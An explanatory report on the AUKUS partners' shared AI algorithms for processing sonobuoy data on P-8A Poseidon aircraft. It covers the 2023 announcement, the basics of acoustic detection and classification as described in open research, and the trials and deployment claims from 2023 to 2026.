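# AUKUS shared AI algorithms for sonobuoy processing on P-8A Poseidon aircraft

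## What the three countries announced in December 2023

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have jointly developed artificial intelligence software that processes underwater sound to help patrol aircraft crews find submarines. The sound comes from sonobuoys, floating sensors that the aircraft drop into the sea. On 1 December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they would put common algorithms on several military systems, including the P-8A Poseidon, a Boeing aircraft that all three countries fly. By mid-2026 the partners were at different stages. Luke Pollard, a minister at the UK Ministry of Defence, told Parliament in a written answer, *Boeing P-8* (2026), that Britain planned to use the algorithms on its own P-8s "in the future" and was drawing on data and lessons from its partners' deployment in the meantime. Neither the ministers in 2023 nor Pollard in 2026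 gave any figure for how well the software works.

### AUKUS and its two pillars

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. Its work has two "pillars". Under Pillar I, the United States and Britain are helping Australia to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology. It had at least eight working groups in May 2024, according to *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a report for the US Congress (Nicastro, 2024). Six covered undersea systems, quantum technology, AI and autonomy, cyber, hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare, and the other two covered innovation and information sharing. Software that listens for submarines could belong to the undersea group or the AI group. The British government counts the P-8 algorithms as AI work, listing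 them in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), an answer to a question about progress in the AI stream.

Under Pillar I, the United States intends to sell Australia the first submarines in the early 2030s, and the first Australian-built boat is due in the early 2040s. Nicastro reported that some analysts and policymakers expected Pillar II to bring improvements much sooner. Software for an aircraft already in service is an obvious candidate for those earlier improvements.

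Whether Pillar II has met that expectation is disputed. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Bryce Barros argued that successful experiments do not by themselves deliver anything to military users. Barros would judge Pillar II by how well it meets agreed operational requirements and how long it takes to get from an agreed need to first fielding. Outsiders cannot apply either test to the sonobuoy software because the ministers published no requirement or starting date.

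### The aircraft and its sonobuoys

The P-8A is a military derivative of the Boeing 737 airliner. The Wikipedia article *Boeing P-8 Poseidon* dates the aircraft's introduction to November 2013. The P-8A carries torpedoes against submarines and missiles against ships, and its crew also gathers intelligence. The mission crew sits at workstations in the cabin behind the pilots. It includes acoustic operators, who monitor the sonobuoys and judge whether a sound comes from a submarine.

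A sonobuoy is a cylinder that the aircraft drops by parachute over the search area. In the water it separates into a float, which holds a radio transmitter at the surface, and a hydrophone (an underwater microphone), which sinks on a cable to a chosen depth. The buoy radios what it picks up to the aircraft until its battery runs down, and nobody recovers it. Passive buoys only listen, while active buoys send out a pulse of sound and pick up the echo. Crews can also use a field of buoys in which some transmit and others receive. The US Navy is adding one such technique, Multi-Static Active Coherent, for searching wide areas, according to *P-8 Series*, HigherGov's summary of the Navy's budget line for P-8 modifications.

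Each sonobuoy covers a limited area of sea, so a crew lays many. Every buoy adds another stream of sound for the same few operators to follow, and most of that sound comes from waves, animals and merchant ships. The AUKUS algorithms address this workload.

How many aircraft could eventually carry the software? Counts from 2024 gave the United States 120 P-8As, Australia 12 and Britain nine.

- Australia now has 14. The last arrived in May 2026, and according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026) three squadrons, Numbers 11, 12 and 292, operate the fleet from RAAF Base Edinburgh in South Australia.
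- The British figure rests on an older count. Boeing had delivered nine aircraft to the United Kingdom by the time its worldwide total reached 150, as Seapower reported.
- The American figure is uncertain. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *List of active United States naval aircraft* gives 126, with three more on order. L3Harris (2025), a contractor that overhauls the aircraft, put the Navy's fleet at 139. Adding the three on order does not close the gap, so either the two sources count different things or one of them is wrong.

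By either US figure, the US Navy flies between five and six times as many P-8As as its two partners combined. It has requested 12 more for fiscal 2027, at just over $4.2 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy looks to resume purchasing P-8A aircraft*. The Navy expects that to be the last year of production.

The P-8A is being upgraded as the algorithms arrive. In April 2026 the US Navy declared an upgrade called Increment 3 Block 2 ready for initial operations. It adds a new combat system, faster computer processing and more acoustic equipment (Naval Aviation News, *P-8A Poseidon Reaches IOC with Increment 3 Block 2 Modifications*, 2026). Australia plans to fit the same upgrade. A faster computer would suit AI software, but the Navy does not mention AUKUS in its account of the upgrade, and any claim that the algorithms depend on it would be a guess.

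### The statement, phrase by phrase

Lloyd Austin, Richard Marles and Grant Shapps, then the defence ministers of the United States, Australia and Britain, met in California at the headquarters of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The US Department of Defense published their *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023) on 1 December, and the Australian Department of Defence published it under the same title on 2 December, Canberra time. The two-sentence paragraph on anti-submarine warfare has the same wording in both versions.

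The ministers wrote that the partners "have demonstrated and will deploy" the algorithms. This means that by December 2023 the software had worked in some test to the partners' satisfaction, but the ministers did not say where or when, or whether it had processed data from live buoys or old recordings. They also gave no date for deployment, and a country could keep the promise by fitting one squadron's aircraft for a trial or by equipping a whole fleet.

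The ministers gave no date for the sonobuoy work, although they gave dates for other items. In a separate entry on Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), a Pillar II programme for AI and autonomous systems, they listed demonstrations in the UK in April 2023 and in South Australia in October 2023, and aimed for integration into national programmes in 2024. For a network of three space radars, they promised the first site in 2026 and all three by the end of the decade. The sonobuoy date may be missing because it was secret or because the partners had not yet settled a schedule.

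The most ambitious commitment in the paragraph is to "common" algorithms, which the three countries would share instead of each building its own. The UK Ministry of Defence has since confirmed that experts from all three countries worked on them. Because all three fly the same aircraft, they can avoid repeating the work of fitting the software to it. But "common" could mean identical code, models trained on the same recordings, or a shared core that each country retrains for itself. It also didn't require the countries to start at the same time, and Britain started later.

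The software was to run "on multiple systems, including P-8A Maritime Patrol Aircraft". Read literally, that requires at least one system besides the P-8A, but the ministers named none. Reasonable guesses are onshore analysis centres and naval helicopters, which all three countries use with sonobuoys. Later British statements do not identify another system. In remarks reported by UK Defence Journal, the minister Al Carns mentioned only an algorithm for the processing systems of maritime patrol aircraft. The ministers also did not say how many aircraft would receive the software, so the text does not commit any country to equipping its whole P-8A fleet.

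The data was to come from "each nation's sonobuoys", which can be read in two ways. Each country might run the shared software only on signals from its own buoys. Or an Australian crew could drop its buoys, pick up signals from a British field nearby, and process both together. The second arrangement would be more useful in a combined search, but the aircraft would have to receive and decode signals from every partner's buoys, and the algorithms would have to handle differences between the sensors. The wording also does not specify whether the countries exchange the recordings themselves or only the software.

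In their second sentence, the ministers described the benefit as "timely high-volume data analysis", which would improve anti-submarine warfare. This phrase covers speed and quantity, but they set no accuracy targets, either for the share of submarines the software should detect or for false alarms, which are detections reported when no submarine is present. Software can process more data faster and still lead crews to pursue the wrong sounds. In June 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence described the tasks more exactly, writing that the algorithms would help the partners "more quickly identify and locate adversaries", but this is still a claim about speed.

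The ministers gave no budget either. The closest published US budget line is the Navy's for modifying P-8s, for which it requested $320.1 million in fiscal 2026. HigherGov's summary of that line lists acoustic intelligence on foreign submarines, improvements to the sonobuoy launcher and many other upgrades, but no item for AUKUS algorithms. The money could be in a broader entry, a research account or a classified account.

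The partners may have a schedule, a budget and a target that they have not published. The ministers introduced their whole Pillar II list with the warning that "many AUKUS-related advanced capability activities remain classified", and the details of a submarine-hunting system are an obvious thing to withhold. Without those details, the public can hold the governments only to running shared software on some P-8As and at least one other system, at an unstated time.

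Some of the work must predate the announcement, since the ministers described a demonstration in the past tense. The working groups, which include ones on undersea capabilities and AI, date back at least to April 2022, when the White House issued the fact sheet that Nicastro cites for them. *AUKUS partners to expand AI in submarine tracking*, from the Australian technology outlet iTnews, says that Australia's defence department began assembling the skills to feed data into AI models earlier in 2023, but it does not connect the recruitment with sonobuoys. The ministers watched several demonstrations in California. WTTL, a trade newsletter, mentions AI among the subjects, along with air defence and augmented reality, but it is unclear whether the AI shown included the sonobuoy software.

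### Chinese submarines, Russian submarines and the motive

In the best-known report of the announcement, *Navy Will Test AI System To Track Chinese Submarines*, Capaccio (2023) wrote for Bloomberg that the allies were about to test a new way of tracking China's submarines "with greater speed and accuracy". The ministers had said that a demonstration was already complete, and they had not named China or promised anything about accuracy. iTnews followed the announcement more closely and reported the demonstration as completed, though it called Pillar II "long-opaque".

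Bloomberg's reading of the motive is still fair. Nicastro observed that formal US statements on AUKUS generally avoid naming a threat. But politicians in all three countries have been more direct. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, cited "China's growing assertiveness" when the leaders set out their submarine plan in March 2023. A year later Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, linked AUKUS capabilities to a possible conflict across the Taiwan Strait. In their statement, the ministers came closest to naming a threat when they expressed hope for an Indo-Pacific "free from coercion and aggression".

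Capaccio cited the Pentagon's 2023 report on China's military, which put the Chinese fleet at 60 submarines: 48 attack submarines with diesel or air-independent propulsion, six nuclear-powered attack submarines and six nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines. The Pentagon expected the fleet to grow to 65 by 2025 and 80 by 2035. American P-8As already patrol the western Pacific, including the South China Sea. Australia's interest is closer to home. Its air force chief, Stephen Chappell, linked the P-8A fleet to detecting threats across the country's maritime approaches and to a strategy of "deterrence-by-denial", which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail.

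Britain's reasons mostly concern the North Atlantic. Carns linked the algorithm to Atlantic Bastion, the British plan to secure that ocean for itself and for NATO, and in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8 and Type 26 Frigates* (2025) described the underwater threat there as "persistent and growing". Carns did not name Russia in that passage, but Russia's Northern Fleet bases its submarines on the Barents Sea, and they would head for the North Atlantic. Germany is buying P-8s with the same waters in mind. Williams (2026), in *The German navy can't get enough P-8 patrol aircraft*, reported that the German navy wants to track Russian naval activity in the High North.

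The best explanation for the three countries sharing one project is probably that the United States has to watch both oceans. A country with nine or 14 aircraft can record only a limited amount of sound in a limited number of places, and Britain has already acknowledged gaining from its partners' data before flying the software itself. The Americans have far more aircraft, but they also gain from allies who patrol waters that American crews visit less often. Sound travels differently in the warm, shallow seas north of Australia than in the cold, deep water off Norway, so software trained on recordings from only one of these areas could perform poorly in the other.

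## How software finds a submarine in sonobuoy data

The AUKUS code is secret, but its task is decades old and the open literature describes it well. Some of the clearest accounts come from biologists, who use the same military buoys to track whales.

### From the hydrophone to the spectrogram

A submarine under way makes two kinds of noise. Its pumps, motors and propeller shaft turn at steady rates, and each produces a tonal, a steady sound in a narrow band of frequencies. Water rushing past the hull and propeller adds a hiss spread over many frequencies. Tonals are usually easier to pick out because their energy is concentrated, and their frequency gives a clue to which machine made them. For example, a five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a tonal at 10 Hz.

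The hydrophone turns the sound into an electrical signal, which the buoy sends to the aircraft by VHF radio. A common US type transmits at only one watt, from an antenna that reaches just half a metre above the water, according to McDonald's *DIFAR Hydrophone Usage in Whale Research*. A research ship could receive the signal at 22 km on average, and an aircraft can receive it from much farther away because it is higher. The P-8A carries up to 129 buoys, according to AIN's *P-8A Roll Out to U.S. Navy Accelerates With ASW Mission* (2017). It can process 64 of them at once, twice as many as the older P-3, according to a US squadron commander quoted in Key.Aero's *Efficient acquisition effective aeroplane*.

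A computer on the aircraft cuts the incoming signal into short windows and applies a Fourier transform to each. The transform splits the sound into narrow frequency bands, or bins, and measures the energy in each one. Placed side by side in time order, the results form a spectrogram, on which a tonal appears as a line. An operator or a program looks for those lines.

A longer window lets the transform separate tones that are closer in frequency. In a window of T seconds, a tone of frequency f completes f × T cycles. The transform can distinguish two tones if their cycle counts differ by at least about one, so the smallest difference it can separate is about 1/T. A one-second window separates tones about 1 Hz apart, and a ten-second window separates tones about 0.1 Hz apart. Longer windows also make faint tonals easier to detect, because the background noise spreads over more bins while the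 tonal stays in one.

This works only while the tonal stays at one frequency. If a submarine turns towards the buoy at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots), the Doppler effect raises a 100 Hz tonal by a third of a hertz, which is more than three bins with a ten-second window. *DeepLofargram* (2019) notes that a long enough integration time will always enhance a faint straight line, but not one that wanders. The paper proposes a neural network that searches the whole picture for the line.

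### Bearing, position and range

A plain hydrophone gives no direction. Directional buoys add two sensors that measure how the water moves back and forth, one along the north–south axis and one along the east–west axis. They also carry a compass to keep the axes fixed. Sound from due east moves the water only east and west, while sound from the north-east moves it equally along both axes. The ratio between the two movements therefore gives a line through the buoy, and the hydrophone's pressure signal shows which end of the line the sound came from. McDonald checked such bearings against the known track of a blue whale and found a standard deviation of 2.1 degrees. At 10 km, that is an error of about 370 metres.

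A single bearing gives the direction of the source but not its distance. If a second buoy some way off also takes a bearing, the source is where the two bearings cross. Locating the source with plain hydrophones takes at least three buoys, because the software has to use small differences in when the sound reaches each one.

*Software for real-time localization of baleen whale calls using directional sonobuoys* (Miller, Calderan and Gillespie, 2016) describes an open-source program that covers every step from detecting a sound to locating its source. An operator or an automatic detector marks a sound on the spectrogram. The program proposes a bearing, the operator accepts or corrects it, and a map shows where the bearings cross. On an Antarctic voyage in 2015, four acousticians used it to plot 49,167 bearings and obtain 7,363 positions. Two years earlier, five people using a mix of older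 programs had obtained 3,146 positions from more hours of sound. Some of the increase may be because whales called more often in 2015. Even with the new program, the team often had more calls than it could locate in real time.

An active buoy sends out a sound pulse, and the software calculates the target's distance from the time the echo takes to return. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second, so an echo after four seconds has travelled about 6 km out and back, which puts the target about 3 km away. If one buoy transmits and another receives, the echo time gives the total distance from transmitter to target to receiver, which places the target somewhere on an ellipse around the two buoys. More receivers narrow that down to a point.

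The seabed and other objects send back echoes too, and P-8A operators have struggled to tell these from a submarine's. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, examined the aircraft's Multi-Static Active Coherent system in trials that ended in February 2015. The system detected evasive submarines, but operators recognised only a small fraction of its valid detections as possible submarines and spent time pursuing false targets. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 follow-up, *Multistatic Active Coherent (MAC) System*, found that new decision aids had improved operators' performance in some environments. The Navy has since tested an enhanced version of the processing (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Tests MAC-E Signal Processing System for P-8A Poseidon*, 2025). DOT&E's findings concern echoes and predate the AUKUS partnership, but they are the best public evidence that P-8A crews could use help recognising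 a submarine after the equipment has detected it.

### Why false alarms pile up

Passive listening also produces false alarms. Suppose a program monitors 32 buoys, divides the sound from each into 1,000 frequency bins, and checks every bin for a tonal every ten seconds. These numbers are illustrative and are not the P-8A's real settings. With 360 ten-second periods in an hour, the program makes 32 × 1,000 × 360 = 11.52 million checks an hour. If random noise causes a false detection in only one of every million checks, the crew still gets about 11.5 false alarms an hour, or about 23 with 64 buoys.

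With a higher threshold, the program reports a tonal only when the energy in a bin is further above the background. This reduces false alarms, but the program also misses more submarines. If noise power in a bin follows an exponential distribution, one of the usual choices according to *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025), the chance that noise exceeds a threshold of k times its average is e^(−k). If a fluctuating tonal has an average power 20 times that of the noise, signal and noise together average 21 times the noise power, and the chance of detecting the tonal in one window is e^(−k/21).

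| False alarm probability per decision | Threshold (multiple of average noise) | False alarms per hour | Chance of missing the tonal in one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 1,152 | 36% |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 11.5 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 0.12 | 58% |

At the strictest setting, the crew gets one false alarm in almost nine hours, but the program misses the tonal in more than half of all windows.

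Collecting more sound before deciding helps more than a stricter threshold. If the program adds up the energy from six windows, and the tonal stays in its bin for that minute, the same one-in-a-million setting catches this tonal more than 99% of the time. The program can also postpone the yes-or-no decision. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (Bossér, Lundberg Nordenvaad and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that takes in unthresholded sound and keeps updating the probability that a target exists. In a test with real recordings, this approach detected the target at 390 metres instead of 250.

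These methods don't distinguish a submarine from other real sources of sound. A trawler's generator also makes a tonal, usually a louder one than a submarine's, so raising the threshold would remove the submarine first. In busy water, the crew needs to know what kind of machine is making each line, and machine learning is used to help identify it.

### How a classifier learns, and how to test one

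A classifier is a program that assigns a sound to one of several categories. Developers start with recordings whose category they already know, cut them into short clips and turn each clip into a spectrogram. A neural network gives each clip a score for every category. A training program measures how far the scores are from the correct label, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over all the training clips. The developers then test the network on clips they kept out of training.

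*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026), funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is the most useful recent study for judging such systems. It uses recordings from two hydrophones on the seabed off Vancouver, labelled with AIS, the radio signal ships use to broadcast their identity and position. The full collection has 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels. The main test used equal amounts of data for cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and background noise, and each ship's recordings were either all in the training set or all outside it. The best network classified 66.5% of five-second clips correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised background noise fairly easily but often confused cargo ships with tankers.

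The network scores much higher when the same ships can appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers split the same clips at random, which allowed this overlap, its accuracy was 82.6%. On an older dataset called VTUAD, it scored 88.8% with a random split and 41.6% without shared ships. The network had been memorising particular ships and recordings, which helps little in identifying a new ship.

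Many published scores have this weakness. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, retrained a speech-recognition model on DeepShip, a widely used set of recordings of 265 vessels, and reported an accuracy of 99.3%. They divided five-second clips into training and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1 and describe no rule for keeping a ship's clips together. Hashemi and colleagues got 58.8% on DeepShip when no ship appeared in both the training and test sets. They used a different network, so leakage may not explain the whole gap, but the 99.3% is weak evidence of how well the model would do on an unfamiliar ship.

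Huang and colleagues also ran a harder test on recordings of passenger ships made in Spain. Their model identified 29 of the 30 full recordings and 80.3% of the clips, compared with 59–68% of the clips for ordinary image-recognition networks. This is better evidence that prior training on speech helps, but it is still limited because every test clip came from a passenger ship, so a model biased towards answering "passenger" would have done well.

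A navy meets some submarines more than once and wants to identify them when it does, so a realistic test can include vessels the model was trained on as well as new ones. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) tests this mixture by training on older DeepShip recordings and testing on later ones, with almost 60% of the test clips coming from ships new to the model. For the test to be fair, pieces of the same recording can't appear in both the training and test data.

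In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) measured how well software can match a ship's noise to a recording of the same ship on a separate passage. In 96 attempts, each with 98 candidate recordings, a neural network ranked the right ship first 25% of the time, and a conventional program that compares tonals did so 26% of the time. Combining the two raised the figure to 35%. Tyagi concluded that such a system could give an analyst a shortlist but could not identify a ship by itself.

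### Few submarines, many seas, different buoys

All of these studies used surface ships, whose recordings are easy to label because the ships broadcast their identity over AIS. A submerged submarine does not, so a navy can label its sound only if it knows from some other source which boat was there, and it will keep both the recording and the source secret. Friendly submarines can provide samples in exercises, but their machinery differs from that of the boats crews most want to find.

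So far, general-purpose AI has not offered a way around the shortage. *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available audio-language models, which answer questions about sound, on simulated ship noise, sonar pulses and underwater communications. Without special training, the models chose the correct category out of 13 between 2.0% and 13.1% of the time, compared with 7.7% for random guessing.

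The sea also changes the sound on its way to the buoy. Temperature and depth bend its path, and echoes from the surface and seabed arrive slightly late and overlap with the direct sound. McDonald's table of whale detections shows how large the effect can be. Researchers heard blue whales at about 20 km in the north-east Pacific and at 60–100 km in the Antarctic, where the water was quieter and carried sound better. A network trained on recordings from one place can learn that place's echoes and background noise as much as the sound of the target.

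Miller and colleagues note that directional buoys do not respond equally to all frequencies, so software has to correct for this before it can measure loudness. Different countries' buoys can be used together, at least to listen for whales. A 2013 Antarctic voyage described in *Passive acoustic data from sonobuoys* (Miller, Calderan and colleagues, 2014) used 79 Canadian, 81 American and 200 British buoys, with the British ones switched to a compatible signal format. Getting data from three countries' buoys into one computer is therefore probably the easier part of the AUKUS task.

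The harder part is stopping a model from learning the sound of the buoy instead of the submarine. Tyagi tested a network on a mix of two collections of recordings, and it scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Tyagi made comparisons only within one of the collections, the score fell to 0.560. Most of the network's apparent skill had come from recognising where a recording was made. Suppose that most AUKUS recordings of Russian submarines came from British buoys and most recordings of Chinese ones came from Australian buoys. A carelessly trained model could learn to tell the two navies' submarines apart by the sound of the buoys, and would then fail when a British buoy picked up a Chinese submarine.

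Pooling recordings is still the best available way to ease the shortage. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in training raised accuracy by 2.4–2.6 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound added only 0.8–1.3. At that rate, if three partners contributed equal numbers of different vessels, each would gain a modest four points or so over what it could reach alone. Nobody knows whether this holds for submarines.

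A larger benefit might come from several recordings of the same submarine. Tyagi's network failed on unfamiliar ships recorded by a different hydrophone network, ranking the right one first in at most one of 17 attempts. Further training on ships recorded by those hydrophones did not help. Tyagi blamed a lack of ships recorded on several independent occasions. Crews from three countries would collect such recordings if they followed the same submarine through different waters with different buoys, though secrecy and export rules limit what the countries can exchange.

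### Retraining at sea

Retraining can also improve a model after delivery. In July 2026, during the RIMPAC naval exercise off Hawaii, the US Navy and Lockheed Martin tested a system called SensorMAX on two MH-60R helicopters. SensorMAX is a separate project with no publicly known connection to the AUKUS algorithms, but it shows how retraining during an operation can work.

Lockheed Martin (2026) describes a way to update the model while the helicopter is still flying. When the helicopter's sonobuoys capture a new sound, the system passes it to a ground station, where operators label it and retrain the model with it. Retraining takes less than five minutes, and the operators then send a small update back over an encrypted link. The company also says a crew can manage eight buoy feeds at once, twice as many as before.

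The evidence that the system works comes from the manufacturer. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) takes its performance figures from the company's release. In *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* (Fabey), a Lockheed Martin engineer says the system cut seven and a half minutes from initial detection in an earlier trial against a standard training target. The company has published neither a false alarm rate nor the number of runs. Fast retraining is also risky, because a single new recording contains the submarine together with that day's sea and that particular buoy, and five minutes of retraining cannot show which of them the model has learned to recognize. An error from a wrong label would also spread to every helicopter that received the update.

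### What officials say the AUKUS software does

Officials have described the purpose of the AUKUS algorithms but very little about their design. The fullest account is the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), published after the software first flew on an Australian P-8A. In it, Captain Adam Allica, the project's Australian military lead, said the partners had developed several algorithms and models to "collect, analyse and classify undersea data". If Allica used "classify" in the technical sense, at least some of the software assigns sounds to categories rather than only flagging lines on a spectrogram. Michael Moore, another Australian project leader, said the partners had tested new versions against each other. He also credited "the best data and expertise" from across the partnership, which suggests that the countries pooled some kind of data,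 though not necessarily raw recordings.

In the UK government's *AUKUS statement* (2024), the three defence ministers said the intended benefits were faster processing and "improved target identification in congested acoustic environments". This is a sensible goal because operators have the most to sort through in crowded water, but public research also offers the least reassurance there. Hashemi and colleagues excluded every recording with two or more ships near the hydrophone, so their 66.5% result applies to one ship at a time.

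None of the three governments is known to have published the type of model, its training recordings or its error rates. The AUKUS developers may have solved some of the problems above with data that no university has, but outsiders cannot check this.

The Australian account is firmer about the role of the crew. "AI is a helper, not a decider," said Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads work on responsible AI at the air force's innovation unit, and the operators "are always in control". As in the whale-tracking program, the software proposes and a person accepts or rejects. Officials have not described the details that determine how much control this gives operators in practice. If the software only adds markers to the usual display, an operator can still notice a line that it missed, but if it ranks the buoys or hides sounds it classifies as harmless, a busy operator may never check the buoy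 or sound that matters.

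## Trials and deployment from 2023 to 2026

On 15 December 2023, two weeks after the ministers' announcement, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl, 2023) described the first reported use of the software. It wrote that "UK-provided" algorithms had recently processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. It added that the ministers had referred to this work in California, so the work was probably at least part of the demonstration that they described in the past tense.

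Dstl published no results and did not say how many aircraft or flights were involved, or whether the algorithms processed live signals or recordings replayed through the aircraft's computers. It got British software to work with an American aircraft's data, which is a step towards common algorithms but not evidence that the crew got better at finding submarines.

### From "will deploy" to "deployed" in 2024

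In May 2024, Breaking Defense's *P-8 'trilateral algorithm' to hit field this year* reported that the three nations would field the algorithm before the end of the year, making it the first tangible Pillar II technology to be fielded. The article drew on an interview with Michael Horowitz, whose office ran the Pentagon's day-to-day work on AUKUS. Horowitz was more cautious in his quoted remarks, saying that the algorithm was "transitioning into the P-8 program". In American procurement, a transition is the handover from researchers to the office that buys and maintains the equipment, and it can take years. Horowitz also warned that the three countries might not field Pillar II technology at the same time.

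Horowitz said in the interview that with the algorithm "we can access and process sonobuoy data from each other's sonobuoys". This helps clarify the 2023 announcement, as it seems to describe crews using a partner's buoys rather than running shared software on their own buoys. But software that can read a partner's buoys may not be able to recognise a submarine. The project includes several algorithms, so the partners could have fielded one for exchanging data in 2024 while they were still testing the classifiers.

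The defence ministers met in London on 26 September 2024 and switched to the past tense, writing in a statement published by the UK government that the partners had "demonstrated and deployed" the algorithms on P-8As. They also welcomed plans to "scale" the technology in 2025. They no longer mentioned the "multiple systems" of the 2023 announcement and did not say whose P-8As they meant.

Australia first flew the software in July 2025, and Britain had not flown it as of June 2026. If the ministers' statement was accurate, the aircraft must therefore have been American.

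### Black Widow and Talisman Sabre

In March 2025 the partners took new versions of the software to Black Widow, a US Navy exercise off Hawaii in which ships, submarines and aircraft hunt a simulated enemy submarine. Halldale's *Navy Conducts Advanced Undersea Warfare Training* (2025) lists two destroyers, two Virginia-class nuclear submarines, P-8As and MH-60R helicopters among the participants. It names no foreign units, so the P-8As were presumably American. The article does not mention AI, but Michael Moore, the Australian project leader, told the Australian Department of Defence that the partners had tested the new versions "against each other" during the exercise.

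An exercise of this kind suits such a comparison because the organisers can reconstruct where the target submarine was at each moment and count how often each version found it, how long that took and how many false alarms there were. If every version processes the same sound, differences in the weather or the crew's skill cannot affect the ranking. Moore did not say whether the partners worked this way or which version did best. It is also unclear whether the algorithms ran on an aircraft in flight or on recordings afterwards.

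Four months later the software flew on an Australian P-8A for the first time, with 11 Squadron during Talisman Sabre, a large multinational exercise in Australia. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the AI operated "live within the aircraft's systems" and assisted the crew in real time. This wording rules out a replay of recordings on the ground, and no government has described any other test of the software as specifically.

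All three countries contributed to the algorithms. A navy office, the Maritime Integrated Capabilities Branch, led Australia's part of the development, although an air force crew flew the aircraft. The department places the project in Pillar II's undersea warfare stream, whereas the British government reports it under AI. The department did not say how long the flight lasted, whether there was a submarine to find, or what the software detected.

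No later P-8A flight is on the public record. The Australian Department of Defence's list of Pillar II activities runs to July 2026, but its entry for that month's RIMPAC exercise concerns undersea vehicles. The AI sonar that Peck reported from RIMPAC was the separate SensorMAX system.

The defence ministers met again in Singapore on 30 May 2026. They chose equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles as the first Pillar II "signature project", according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. Their joint statement did not mention the P-8A algorithms. The omission is weak evidence about the software's progress, because the ministers had already announced the software twice and had a new project to promote.

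### Britain is still waiting

On 2 June 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence told Parliament that the partners had developed the algorithms "for use on AUKUS nations' P8 aircraft". This wording could include aircraft already flying with the Royal Air Force (RAF). The next day, an MP asked in question 6569 whether AI had been deployed on the RAF's P-8s.

Luke Pollard replied for the UK Ministry of Defence on 10 June that the algorithms "are planned to be flown on our P8 aircraft in the future". His answer implies that RAF Poseidons did not yet have them. The Royal Australian Air Force understood it the same way and said so on a learning page.

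Britain supplied the algorithms for the first reported American test, but two and a half years later it had not flown them on its own aircraft. Pollard gave neither a reason nor a date. The size of the fleet may partly explain the delay. Britain has nine aircraft, so taking one away for modification and testing removes 11% of the force, whereas the US Navy would lose less than 1%. Britain receives data and lessons from its partners, which can help its scientists improve the software but do not yet help RAF operators searching the North Atlantic.

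### What officials mean by "deployed"

In September 2024, the ministers said that the partners had deployed the algorithms, but Australia celebrated a first flight ten months later. Both can be true, partly because the ministers did not name a fleet and partly because officials use "deployed" loosely. For example, the Australian Department of Defence says in its list of activities that the partners "deployed" the algorithms at Talisman Sabre, where one aircraft used them during a single exercise. The department had earlier called the same event a "successful demonstration".

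The ministers used the word "deploy" no more strictly. Elsewhere in their September 2024 statement, they said the partners had demonstrated in March that they could "rapidly co-develop and deploy" a different set of algorithms, for finding targets to strike. They then welcomed plans to explore introducing these into operational units "in the coming years", so they did not think deploying an algorithm required giving it to an operational unit. By that standard, running the sonobuoy software on one American P-8A in one exercise would have counted as deployment.

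The United States appears to have gone further. Horowitz spoke of a transition into the P-8 programme, and Pollard wrote in June 2026 that Britain was "currently" benefiting from what its partners had learned from deployment. Most likely, some American crews have used the software in more than a single trial, but no government has said that it is standard equipment on any fleet.

| Country | Promise | Delivery on the public record | Still unknown |
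|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deployment on P-8As (December 2023); fielding by the end of 2024 (reported in May 2024) | British algorithms processed data on US aircraft by December 2023; deployment by September 2024, by elimination on US P-8As | Number of aircraft; whether crews use the software routinely |
| Australia | Deployment on P-8As (December 2023) | First flight on one P-8A in July 2025 | Any use since that exercise |
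| United Kingdom | Deployment on P-8As (December 2023) | No flight on an RAF P-8A by 10 June 2026 | Date of the first flight |

The September 2024 plan to scale the technology in 2025 covered the whole partnership. The only expansion that the governments have described from that year is one Australian flight, which took the software to a second country's aircraft but was a modest result relative to the plan.

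### Is the software in routine American service?

The US Navy, which has the largest P-8A fleet, has made no formal public declaration confirming deployment of the AUKUS algorithms. It made a formal declaration for its Increment 3 Block 2 upgrade, but the announcement from Naval Air Systems Command does not mention AI.

For fiscal 2026 the US Navy requested $52.5 million for research on acoustic sensors and processing, mainly for the P-8A, according to HigherGov's *Acoustic Search Sensors*. Part of the request is for a programme called Advanced Product Build, which adds mature technology from the Navy's research office, small businesses and university research centres to the Navy's software for processing submarine sounds. Its priorities are more automation, less clutter and better displays for operators. An algorithm that sorts sonobuoy data would fit well, and the Navy could include one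 in a routine software release without using the name AUKUS.

Spending on this line rose from $47.7 million in 2023 to $60.1 million in 2024, the year the partners were supposed to field the algorithm. At least part of the increase came from funds Congress added that year to modernise sonobuoys for use from high altitude, so the rise cannot all be attributed to AUKUS.

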